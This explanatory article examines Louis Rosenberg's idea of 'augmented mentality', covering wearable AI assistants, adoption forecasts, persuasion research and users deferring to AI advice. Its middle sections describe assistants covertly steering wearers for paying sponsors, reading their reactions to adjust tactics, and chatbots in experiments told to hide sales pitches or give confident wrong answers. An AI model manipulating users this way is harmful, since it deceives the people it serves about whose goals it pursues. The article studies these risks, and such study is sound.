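# Louis Rosenberg on "augmented mentality" and AI assistants in wearable devices

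## What augmented mentality means and why Rosenberg expects it to spread

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg uses the term "augmented mentality" for AI assistants in glasses, earbuds and other wearable devices that change how the wearer thinks, feels and acts. Such an assistant uses cameras and microphones to follow what the wearer is doing, and it offers information or advice without being asked. Rosenberg has used the phrase since January 2024, both to describe the technology's promise and to warn about it. He expects most people to live with a context-aware assistant by 2030, mainly because people without one will feel at a disadvantage.

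Rosenberg comes to the subject from augmented reality, which places virtual objects in a person's view so that they seem part of the real surroundings. In the early 1990s he developed a system called Virtual Fixtures at a US Air Force laboratory. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes it as the first system to combine real and virtual objects into a single reality for its users. At the time, he called the technique "perceptual overlays". He later founded the virtual reality company Immersion, the augmented reality company Outland Research and the AI company Unanimous AI.

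### From perceptual overlays to the Whisperverse

The new phrase appeared in the title of an essay, "Why 2024 will be the year of Augmented Mentality", published in the technology magazine VentureBeat on 1 January 2024, according to Rosenberg's list of *Writings*. A second essay, "The Age of Augmented Mentality", followed two weeks later in the online magazine Predict. Liarokapis (2024) summarized the VentureBeat essay within days in the blog post *Augmented Mentality*. An assistant whispers to its wearer in the aisles of a crowded store, at the children's doctor and in front of the kitchen cupboard. It names plants on a hike or suggests a dish from whatever is in the refrigerator. The assistant could also persuade and manipulate its wearer, particularly if companies use it for advertising.

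Rosenberg thought the moment had come because of multimodal AI models, which take in images, sound or video as well as text. He counted OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, less than a year before he wrote, as the first mainstream one. The model that interested him most was Meta's AnyMAL, which also takes in motion data and so could let an assistant adjust to how the wearer is moving. Meta (2025) later credited the AnyMAL research with a crucial part in bringing multimodal AI to its Ray-Ban glasses. Michael Abrash, chief scientist of Meta's Reality Labs, similarly recalls in *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* that the plan for context-aware AI always had a box at the top reading "And then a miracle occurs", and that large language models turned out to be the miracle.

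Rosenberg explained why he chose the word "mentality" in an essay for Big Think in the autumn of 2024. He said the field lacked a word for assistants that coach people through the day, much as it had once lacked the phrase "augmented reality", and he wanted one that pointed to changes in how people "think, feel, and act". He describes augmented mentality as a branch of computing in that essay, and as a capability that assistants add to augmented reality in the later book chapter on manipulation. In both, the effect on the wearer is the same and the hardware is secondary.

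Convincing augmented reality is hard to build, which matters for the timetable. The chapter counts a display as augmented reality only if the brain fits the virtual object into its model of the surroundings, whereas ordinary smart glasses merely annotate the view. Rosenberg compares this to a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud, and who feels it in the hand but perceives soft ground a step ahead. For the brain to accept virtual objects in the same way, a device has to keep sight, sound and touch closely aligned. In the Virtual Fixtures work, a lag of 70 milliseconds between them could spoil the effect. A voice in the ear doesn't need that alignment, and most of what Rosenberg promises for the near term needs a camera, a microphone and an earpiece.

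In *Enter the 'Whisperverse'*, a VentureBeat version of the autumn 2024 essay, Rosenberg named the voice-only form the "Whisperverse", meaning daily life with an AI voice advising people through their ears. The voice reminds wearers to collect their dry cleaning when passing by, finds their car in a stadium lot, and tells them the name of a colleague coming down the hall. It may also tell them what to say on a date.

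Rosenberg expects the assistants to become visible to the wearer later, by the early 2030s, as small flying creatures, since a human-sized figure following someone all day "would be creepy". He calls them "electronic life facilitators", or ELFs, a name from "Carbon Dating", a science fiction story he wrote in 2020. One of them might guide a shopper through a Costco warehouse to the items on a list. He thinks they will look cute in order to earn trust.

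### A tool or an ability

In another VentureBeat essay, *Why context-aware AI agents will give us superpowers in 2025*, Rosenberg distinguished such an assistant from a phone by contrasting abilities with tools. He describes a tool, such as a car or a computer, as an external object that people use to overcome a limitation. An ability feels like part of the person and is instantly available. Humans invented language and mathematics, but he counts both as abilities because people who have learned them carry them around and hardly think of them as technology. He predicted that people would also experience context-aware assistants as abilities, and that large technology companies would begin to shift from selling tools to selling abilities in 2025.

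The comparison with language and mathematics is weaker than it looks, because someone who has learned arithmetic keeps it when the battery runs out, and no company can revise it overnight. Rosenberg partly concedes this when he jokes that they need no service plan. So the distinction describes how using the assistant will feel. It doesn't settle where the ability is located, which on any ordinary account is in the device and on the provider's servers.

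He seems to have reached a similar view himself. In an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future project, Rosenberg (2026) drops "ability" and calls the assistant a prosthetic. A bicycle amplifies the rider's effort, and the rider steers. A worn assistant also takes input from its user, but its output influences what the user does next, so it becomes hard to tell who is in control. "Prosthetic" keeps the closeness to the body that "ability" was meant to capture, without implying that the skill belongs to the wearer.

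### How the device works, and the shop across the street

The process starts with cameras and microphones recording the wearer's day, and they have to be running before anyone asks for anything. The University of Michigan's *Kickstarter for Buddie*, about a pair of AI earbuds, gives the example of a user asking for a new acquaintance's name. The software can answer only if the microphones were on during the introduction.

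A multimodal model then uses the recordings to estimate where the wearer is, what has caught their attention and what they are trying to do. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a paper covering Meta's work on wearable assistants, describes one approach, training a model to predict the wearer's goals directly from what the device records.

The assistant then has to decide what to say and whether to say it now. This is probably the hardest part, because a remark that would help at a desk is a nuisance during a conversation. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-based memory aid, cites a smart-glasses system called ProMemAssist that models how much the wearer is holding in mind and weighs the value of a reminder against the disruption it would cause.

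The advice reaches the wearer as a voice, or as text and images if the glasses have a display. The wearer can reply by whispering, or by nodding or shaking their head, which sensors in the glasses detect. Rosenberg thinks people will often reply without noticing. The reply becomes new input, and the process repeats.

In the superpowers essay, Rosenberg gives the example of a shop across the street. Today, someone who wonders when it opens takes out a phone, enters the shop's name and looks up the hours. With AI glasses, the wearer looks at the shop, whispers "I wonder when it opens?" and hears "10:30 AM". The wearer doesn't have to name the shop because it is in the camera's view.

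Rosenberg predicts that by 2030 the wearer will only mouth the question, and the device will work out the words from the lips and from muscle signals. Mouthing is more private than whispering and works on a noisy street, and he thinks it will feel more like using one's own mind. By 2035, the wearer may only need to think about mouthing the words, and the device would interpret the very faint muscle signals that result, not brain signals.

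Rosenberg also expects assistants to offer information before the wearer asks for it. If a colleague approaches and the wearer can't place him, the assistant would detect the unease and supply "Gregg from engineering". A shopper who picks up a can of soup would hear about its carbohydrates, or whether Walmart sells it for less. The assistant would also read other people's faces for their moods and intentions, and coach the wearer to be more persuasive with them. These are much stronger claims than the one about opening hours, because the device can find a shop's hours on a website but has to guess that the wearer wants to know them.

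### Memoro, a working example

Researchers have tested this kind of guessing on a small scale. MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* is a memory aid that transcribes the wearer's conversations through a bone-conduction headset, which carries sound through the skull and leaves the ears open. The software keeps the last 75 characters of the transcript as its current context and stores everything older in a database. It searches the database by meaning, so it can match a question about outdoor hobbies to a remark about hiking. When the wearer presses a button, the software retrieves the ten closest passages, and a language model writes an answer and shortens it to a word or two.

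The wearer can use it in two ways. In Query Mode, the wearer asks a short question such as "What was the third thing?" In Queryless Mode, the wearer presses the button mid-sentence, and the model infers what is missing. For example, someone who has mentioned eggs and bread but can't remember the next item on the shopping list hears "Bananas".

Twenty people aged 18 to 32 tried Memoro in a laboratory. They listened to two-minute descriptions of invented people, which the researchers had written to include more detail than anyone could easily remember. They then did a maths task to clear their short-term memory and discussed the invented people with a researcher. Each participant did this with no system, with a plain language-model assistant and with each of Memoro's two modes.

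| | No system | Plain assistant | Query Mode | Queryless Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall (out of 100) | 43.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Felt natural in conversation (out of 7) | 5.75 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| Incorrect answers | – | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Average wait for an answer | – | 1.4 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |

Participants' ratings of their own confidence nearly doubled, but these ratings don't measure how much they got right. MIT Media Lab also reports that Memoro preserved the quality of conversation. This is true of attention, concentration, eye contact and how relaxed people felt, where the differences were not significant, but naturalness fell by more than a point with every system.

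The error rates bear most directly on Rosenberg's forecast. When Memoro had to infer the question, nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong. One participant wanted the surname of an author called Ursula, but the model inferred a question about somebody's hobbies. Memoro ran on GPT-3, which is very old by now, and a current model would surely make fewer such errors. A better model may not improve naturalness much, since that score dropped about as much with the plain assistant as with Memoro. Still, half of the participants liked Queryless Mode best despite its mistakes, which is decent evidence for Rosenberg's hunch that people enjoy not having to ask.

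Even Queryless Mode needed a button press. A second version offered reminders unasked, based on commitments in the wearer's own speech. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore it in daily life for ten days, recording over 140 hours of speech and using the memory functions more than 460 times. They used it to manage appointments and prepare for sensitive conversations, and the researchers concluded that continuous recording came to seem "integral" to them instead of intrusive. But each person averaged only about an hour and a half of recorded speech and fewer than five uses a day, so the device was a handy aid but fell short of a voice that accompanies every activity.

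*Memento* (2026), a trial of unprompted reminders in augmented reality glasses, is consistent with this. Its designers limited the system to one such reminder every 24 hours. Participants liked getting weather and traffic updates before looking them up, but one said, "I cannot say it changed my routines yet."

### Why going without would feel like a handicap

Rosenberg expects competition, as well as convenience, to drive adoption. An assistant that supplies names, facts and witty remarks gives its wearer an advantage over people who lack one. As more people get one, those abilities become the norm, and people without an assistant fall behind. The Whisperverse essay describes an "arms race among the public" and predicts that joining it "will not feel like a choice". Rosenberg thinks this pressure will overcome even serious worries about privacy and manipulation, which he shares. The superpowers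 essay adds a race among companies to sell the abilities, and presumably each race would speed up the other. His chapter on manipulation suggests that the devices could replace the phone as people's main interface within about five years.

Rosenberg's argument is about relative position, so it applies only where people compete or compare themselves. Several of his examples fall outside it. A driver who finds a parked car quickly does not harm another who is still searching. Quoting the right figure in a meeting or charming a date does put others at a disadvantage, but the help has to be reliable and smooth enough that the other person does not mind it. The Memoro participants felt less natural when they used an assistant, which is a reason to doubt that the help would be smooth enough.

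Rosenberg also assumes that the advantage comes from wearing the device, but much of it might come from the AI, which a phone can deliver too. The *REMORA* paper points out that earlier memory aids reach only people who can "obtain, wear and tolerate" a dedicated wearable, and it questions that dependence. If a phone gives most of the benefit, people without glasses are only slightly behind and feel little pressure to buy them. Rosenberg's best answer would be the example of the shop across the street, where the glasses save wearers from having to describe what they are looking at. Neither the Memoro study nor the Memento trial addresses whether that saving is large enough to make people who choose not to wear glasses feel handicapped.

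Device makers promise much the same thing. In *Contextual AI & the Future of Human Connection*, Meta's account of its 2025 developer conference, Abrash describes AI that sees and hears what its user does and will "massively amplify our potential". It would find lost keys, bring up relevant notes during a meeting, and turn up a friend's voice in a noisy room before the wearer thought to ask. His colleague Richard Newcombe speaks of "superhuman memory" and of individuals gaining the power of entire companies. If that came true, people without it would be at a disadvantage. This agreement shows that Rosenberg has read the industry's intentions correctly, but it is weaker evidence of what buyers will do, because Meta sells glasses and has an interest in promoting them.

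### The forecasts against the market

Rosenberg wrote in 2024 that AI glasses would be a major battleground for the mobile industry by 2027, and this looks about right. Google announced its Android XR operating system for glasses and headsets that December, with Samsung as a partner. In 2025 Meta released the Ray-Ban Display, which shows the wearer visual information, with a wristband for silent input. ASME's *Engineered to Redefine Reality*, on the 2026 market, lists directions, calendar appointments, a teleprompter and live captions among the functions of consumer glasses. The World Economic Forum's *How could wearable AI augment daily life and connection?* (2026) adds live translation and a service that connects wearers with impaired vision to a human volunteer who guides them. Most of these functions are useful but still far from an assistant that anticipates what its wearer wants to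 know.

The forecast that a majority of people will use context-aware assistants by 2030 is much bolder. According to an undated post by the blockchain company Monad, Ray-Ban Meta glasses had sold more than two million pairs since their launch in 2023 and held over 60 per cent of the market. Sales have presumably grown since. But a bare majority of Americans alone would be some 170 million people, and people who buy the glasses may not use the assistant every day. To reach a majority in four years, AI glasses or earbuds would have to spread about as fast as smartphones did.

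Rosenberg places silent speech in 2035, but it already exists as a prototype. Quittner, in *'Near Telepathic' Wearable Lets You Communicate Silently With Devices*, reports on AlterEgo, a Boston startup that unveiled its device in September 2025. The device detects faint signals in the muscles of the face and throat when a person says words internally, decodes them with machine learning, and answers through bone conduction. An MIT prototype could already control simple systems this way in 2018, before Rosenberg made his forecast. In 2025 there was still no product, and AlterEgo had given no launch date. Rosenberg's dates make more sense as guesses about when such sensors will be cheap and dependable enough to build into ordinary glasses.

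Forecasts in this field tend to run early. In 2025, Abrash looked back on predictions from 2016 and said that the future was arriving "just later than expected". Some of the delay has had little to do with engineering. An article in Scientific American names privacy as the most pressing obstacle for AI wearables and cites Google Glass, the camera glasses of the early 2010s, whose wearers became known as "Glassholes". Cinemas and bars banned them. The article also mentions Humane's AI Pin, a screenless assistant that failed because it worked badly.

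Better models can fix a product that works badly, but they don't address the objection to Google Glass. That objection also weakens the adoption argument, because where a bar or an employer bans the glasses, the wearer is the one at a disadvantage. The older people who tested Memoro came to accept constant recording because it helped them, but the headset also recorded the people they talked to, who got nothing in return. Memoro's designers assumed in the first version that someone had already dealt with consent. Participants in a laboratory can sign a form, but a wearer walking down the street has no practical way to ask everyone within range of the microphone.

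## How a wearable assistant could steer its wearer

The device's cameras and microphones record bystanders, but they record the wearer most of all, and this worries Rosenberg more. An assistant that can tell how its wearer reacted to one remark can use that reaction to choose the next. If a company has paid for a particular outcome, the assistant can keep adjusting what it says until the wearer is persuaded. Rosenberg calls this danger the AI manipulation problem, and in his chapter on augmented reality he explains it by comparing the wearer to a house with a thermostat.

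### The thermostat

A thermostat runs a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system acts, measures the result and adjusts its next action to get closer to a goal. It turns the heater on when the house is colder than the set temperature and off when the house is warm enough. It can work without a model of how the house loses heat, because each new reading corrects the last error. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such loops, divides them into parts, and Rosenberg finds a counterpart for each in AI eyewear.

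| Part of the loop | In the house | Around the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature on the dial | An "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to enter a certain shop and buy a certain product |
| Sensor | The thermometer | Cameras, microphones and location tracking, perhaps with eye trackers and heart-rate monitors |
| Controller | The thermostat, which switches the heater | A generative AI model that chooses what the wearer sees and hears |
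| System | The house | The wearer |

In the loop Rosenberg describes, the AI tries to influence the wearer, detects the wearer's reaction, changes its tactics, and repeats these steps until it achieves the intended influence. A billboard can only do the first step. Online advertisers can also see who clicked and change the next advertisement, but they learn little from a click about why someone was interested. Rosenberg's loop would run within a single conversation, and he thinks it could be more effective than any earlier form of targeted manipulation.

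The thermostat comparison fits selling better than propaganda. A thermometer measures what the thermostat controls, and a camera can likewise show whether the wearer bought the can of soup. Beliefs are harder to measure. A wearer's pupils may widen because of interest, annoyance or dimmer light, and an assistant that misreads them will adjust in the wrong direction. Yet Rosenberg writes that using AI to sell people more "is not a societal threat", and worries instead that others will use the same tactics for propaganda and disinformation.

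The four steps also describe plenty of harmless behaviour, such as a maths teacher trying an explanation, seeing a blank face and trying another. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. On this view, the loop makes an assistant more effective, but the assistant becomes manipulative only when it deceives the wearer, for instance by hiding whose objective it is pursuing.

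### The couple at the next table

Rosenberg's main example is a man wearing augmented reality glasses in a coffeehouse. He is thinking of buying a car, and a sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. While he looks the other way, the system places a simulated couple at the next table, realistic enough to pass for customers. They chat about nothing in particular, loudly enough for him to hear. The system tracks his gaze and pupils and detects other signs that he has begun to listen, such as a slight smile at a joke.

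The couple then talk about how happy they are with their new car. If he pays closer attention when they mention the engine, they say more about performance, and if his attention fades when they get to the sound system, they drop it. He never speaks to them, and he doesn't know that they are choosing what to say based on his face.

Only the couple need full augmented reality, because the man has to accept them as people in the room. Some of Rosenberg's other examples also need it, such as a passer-by whose team jersey advertises a sports bar a few blocks ahead, or a simulated construction fence that hides a homeless encampment. Adjusting the sales talk takes a language model. Detecting the man's reactions takes more than the cameras on ordinary smart glasses, which point outwards and miss the wearer's smile, and reading his pupils requires an eye tracker.

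An earbud collects less information, but enough to complete a cruder feedback loop. It can pick up the wearer's words and tone of voice, and a paired phone can register whether the wearer later visited the dealership. The assistant could recommend a car, hear "too expensive", mention a financing offer and learn whether the offer worked.

Someone with an earbud would be deceived differently from the man in the coffeehouse, who doesn't know that anyone is addressing him. The wearer knows that the assistant is talking but may not know who is paying for the advice. Experiments with chatbots can test this kind of deception, so they are more relevant to the Whisperverse than to the coffeehouse.

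A prototype called Mirai, which Cathy Fang, Pattie Maes and colleagues presented in 2025, already has most of the parts needed to steer a wearer. It uses a worn camera and live speech processing to work out what the wearer is about to do, then offers unprompted nudges toward the wearer's own goals in a clone of the wearer's voice. Its developers demonstrated it with scenarios about diet, productivity at work and communication skills, but left a long-term study in everyday settings for later, so how well it changes behaviour is still an open question. A company running similar hardware could replace the wearer's goal with a sponsor's, and the wearer would hear the same voice. Rosenberg's chapter warns about AI agents that copy a person's vocal features to win trust.

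Rosenberg also lists reasons why the wearer would be the weaker party in such a conversation. The AI may have data on the wearer's age, politics and favourite team, while the wearer knows nothing real about the AI. It can detect feelings in a face or voice, but any feelings it displays are fabricated. The platform keeps a record of which tactics worked, even if the wearer seems to meet a different character each time. The AI can pick convenient facts from a huge store faster than anyone could check them, and its developers can train it in sales, psychology and game theory. As an example of such strategic skill, Rosenberg cites DeepNash, a 2022 DeepMind system that learned to bluff human opponents at the board game Stratego. He also lists the AI's greater intelligence and the authority that comes with it.

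### Winning an open argument

AI needs few of these advantages to out-argue people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

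The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3 per cent. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, with no face or voice to read.

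The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its replies. They averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters typed about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. This is close to Rosenberg's information asymmetry, and in his chapter he predicts an "overwhelming barrage of factual information".

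The length of the AI's replies is also a reason to doubt that whispered advice would be as persuasive. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 294-word reply lasts about two minutes, which is too long for someone choosing soup. The remarks that Rosenberg imagines are a few words long. An assistant limited to short remarks would lose much of the AI's advantage, though it might still match a very good human persuader, and it would be with its wearer all day, as few human persuaders are.

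Rosenberg's claim that dialogue sells better than a brochure is better supported. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments led by Hackenburg, found that a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in their later experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A wearable assistant could bring the subject up again every week, but the researchers say repeated conversations still need testing.

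Researchers have studied speech less than text. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 4,300 American adults discussed defence spending or aid to the poor with an AI on the phone. Whether the AI had a male or female voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was. This is mild evidence against Rosenberg's prediction that AI agents will gain influence by adapting their gender and voice to each listener. The evidence is only mild because the researchers assigned the voices at random instead of choosing one to suit each person.

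### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The fear of the Whisperverse is mostly about persuasion that is less obvious than a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this most directly, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave everyone a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

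Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The researchers point out that a chatbot can't force its user into an open argument, and conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the risk to democracy.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a voice could slowly change people's politics without their noticing. It doesn't settle the question for wearables, because the chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the topic. An assistant that hears the radio news and the talk at dinner would have many more chances to comment, and Rosenberg expects it to speak unasked. But each unrequested comment on economic policy would make the campaign easier to notice, and an annoyed wearer can take the earbud out.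 The gap between 1 point and 21 may also shrink over time, because the effect of an open conversation fades.

There is a similar gap outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuaders, yet there is no evidence that they work in the real world. Part of the reason may be that few people will discuss policy with a machine for 14 minutes unless a researcher pays them, as Hackenburg and colleagues note about their own results. A wearable assistant would partly avoid this problem because its wearer would already be listening to it. But the wearer would be listening for directions and colleagues' names, which is very different from staying attentive through an argument about public spending.

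### Books and index funds

Covert steering works much better when people are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle title to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

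| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

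The last row is the closest to Rosenberg's worry. Hiding the sales pitch roughly halved its effect, which fits the finding that covert political argument is weaker than open argument. But the chatbot still achieved twice the rate expected by chance, and fewer than one participant in six noticed any bias. This is conversational advertising, which is paid promotion that an AI delivers during a conversation. The chatbot needed no sensors, profile or long acquaintance with the customer.

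The stakes were small. Afterwards, participants could swap the book for one dollar, and in every group most did. Salvi and colleagues stress that people who had been through the sales pitch kept their books about as often as everyone else, and they take this as a sign of real conviction. It might equally mean that few people cared much which book they got. People with no strong preference are easy to steer, and steering them does little harm.

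Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) answer part of this objection in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. A wearer who hears that Walmart sells the soup for less is in much the same position, except that the wearer could check the price.

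Buying probably differs from politics because the shopper wants help. Someone asking for a book has no prior view to defend and decides on the spot, whereas the political chatbot had to argue against an opinion its user already held. People also seem ready to follow AI advice on more serious matters. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Luettgau and colleagues with 6,474 people, in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. That advice had no sponsor, but a sponsor would benefit from the same willingness.

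### When the wearer knows

Knowing about the steering gives people only limited protection. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop reduced the choice of sponsored titles by less than 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Greubel and colleagues told some of their investors that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome, but this didn't weaken its influence. In an experiment by Werner and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who realized that an assistant was steering them often chose the promoted product anyway.

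Warnings work better in politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people who had read the warning argued back more. The labels may have achieved so little because a shopper can reasonably think that a sponsored book is still a good book, while a warning of political bias is harder to dismiss.

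Without such a warning, people may be less guarded with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it. So an assistant that says it is an AI doesn't necessarily put its wearer on guard.

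Timely warnings can make people less likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a chatbot and alerts the user to flattery, bias towards a brand and other manipulative tactics. They tested it on 150 people who were planning a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use these tactics. Participants followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without the tool, and 53.7 per cent with immediate warnings that needed no reply. Making people write a response to each warning brought no clear benefit.

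The study had no group with an honest chatbot, so the 71.7 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the tactics themselves. Participants followed the flattering chatbot 77 per cent of the time but the biased brand recommendations only 29 per cent of the time, which is much weaker steering than in the bookshop. This may be because the chatbot named both brands, which made them easy to compare. A wearable assistant that mentioned only one brand would not give its wearer that comparison.

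### Adapting to the body over months

A chatbot already runs a simple version of Rosenberg's loop by reading each reply and adjusting its next message. But in these experiments it had only the words people chose to type or say. The man in the coffeehouse also reveals his reactions through his eyes and breathing. No one has measured whether an AI that can read such signals persuades people better than one that can't, or whether it becomes more persuasive over months with the same person.

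The closest test of a worn device involved fact-checking. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a controlled study by Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that continuous monitoring made people better at telling true claims from false ones, without measurable extra mental effort. When the monitor was wrong, it could also lead them away from accurate information. This suggests that discreet prompts from a wearable can shift beliefs toward or away from the truth, at least for a short time.

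Over months of use, the platform would learn which remarks work, as Rosenberg's continuity asymmetry predicts, but a wearer who has bought several disappointing products on its advice may stop listening. Bodily signals may also be too ambiguous to be useful for anything except holding attention. To find out, researchers would have to give people identical devices, let only half of the devices adapt to their wearers' reactions, and compare what the two groups buy and believe. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of hearing the same voice all day.

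## Whether constant advice weakens judgment

Rosenberg also worries about assistants that no sponsor pays to steer the wearer. If an assistant's advice is nearly always better than what the wearer would have come up with, the wearer may stop reasoning and simply follow it. In a 2025 essay for Big Think, he ranks this above manipulation as the biggest risk of context-aware assistants, and admits he had failed to see it. His 2012 graphic novel *UPGRADE* featured such assistants, called "Spokegens", but the danger there came from the sponsors who paid for them.

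### How a smarter assistant could lead to "blind" deference

The argument begins in Rosenberg's chapter on manipulation, where he uses "intelligence asymmetry" to mean a gap in ability between the AI and its user. He writes that AI had passed human scores on tests of image recognition, speech recognition and reading comprehension by 2020, and has since passed average human scores in coding, medical diagnosis and mathematical problem solving. He expected AI to surpass people in logical reasoning and multi-step planning "within the next few years". Models have since made much of that progress. They now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

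Authority asymmetry is the effect of that gap on people who know about it. People often defer to experts, and Rosenberg expects them to defer even more to an assistant they believe is smarter than they are at nearly everything. He calls this "cognitive supremacy", and worries that many people will "blindly defer" to their assistants instead of thinking critically. The effect depends on reputation as well as ability. An owner may trust a system's advice about an anniversary present because it can prove theorems, even if its judgment about presents is poor.

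In the chapter, deference matters mostly because it makes manipulation easier, but the Big Think essay treats it as harmful in itself. Rosenberg imagines a man walking towards a jewellery shop. His assistant reminds him that his twentieth wedding anniversary is coming up, then helps him pick a present his wife will love, because it knows her tastes better than he does. Nobody has deceived him and the present is a good one, but Rosenberg still fears that people who live like this will become "willing puppets", having handed over abilities "central to our identity as thinking beings".

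Rosenberg argues that the timing of a wearable assistant's advice makes this worse in VentureBeat's *What happens the day after superintelligence*, a companion essay written after the release of GPT-5. People who use a chatbot have to notice a problem and put it into words, whereas a wearable assistant could solve it "before we've had a chance to think for ourselves".

Following a better-informed adviser is often sensible, so it matters whether people do it "blindly". In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw explains why people may be less careful with an AI than with a doctor or a lawyer. A human expert knows one field, isn't always available and sometimes expresses doubt, which prompts the listener to question the advice. An AI will answer on any subject at any hour, and it rarely sounds unsure.

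Rosenberg admits that he once followed his GPS to the end of a dark alley even though things didn't look right. He accepted a wrong answer, which is different from losing a skill, as he would have if years of GPS use had left him unable to read a map. Both differ from delegation, in which a driver who can read maps may let the GPS choose the route in order to watch the traffic. Discussions of AI and thinking often treat these three as the same, although they require different evidence. Researchers can count the wrong answers people accept while using the AI, but they have to take the AI away to find out whether people have lost a skill.

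### Accepting wrong answers

The clearest evidence on wrong answers from AI comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), in which Shaw and his Wharton colleague Gideon Nave report three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most obviously, the ball would cost ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give confident wrong answers to the rest.

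Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions and adopted the wrong answers it gave them over 80 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They also became more confident in their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny and treat it as their own.

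A chatbot that raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong would still help on average if it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Current models get puzzles like these right almost every time, so someone who accepted their answers without checking would usually do better than someone who didn't. The experiments do show that people check too little to catch bad answers. Whether that harms them depends on how often the answers are bad, and Shaw himself says that turning off thought can sometimes be a good thing.

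People checked the chatbot's answers more when they had a reason to. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the third experiment, in which half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among participants who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. A wearer would seldom get such feedback. The man who buys the recommended necklace, for example, never finds out how his own choice would have been received.

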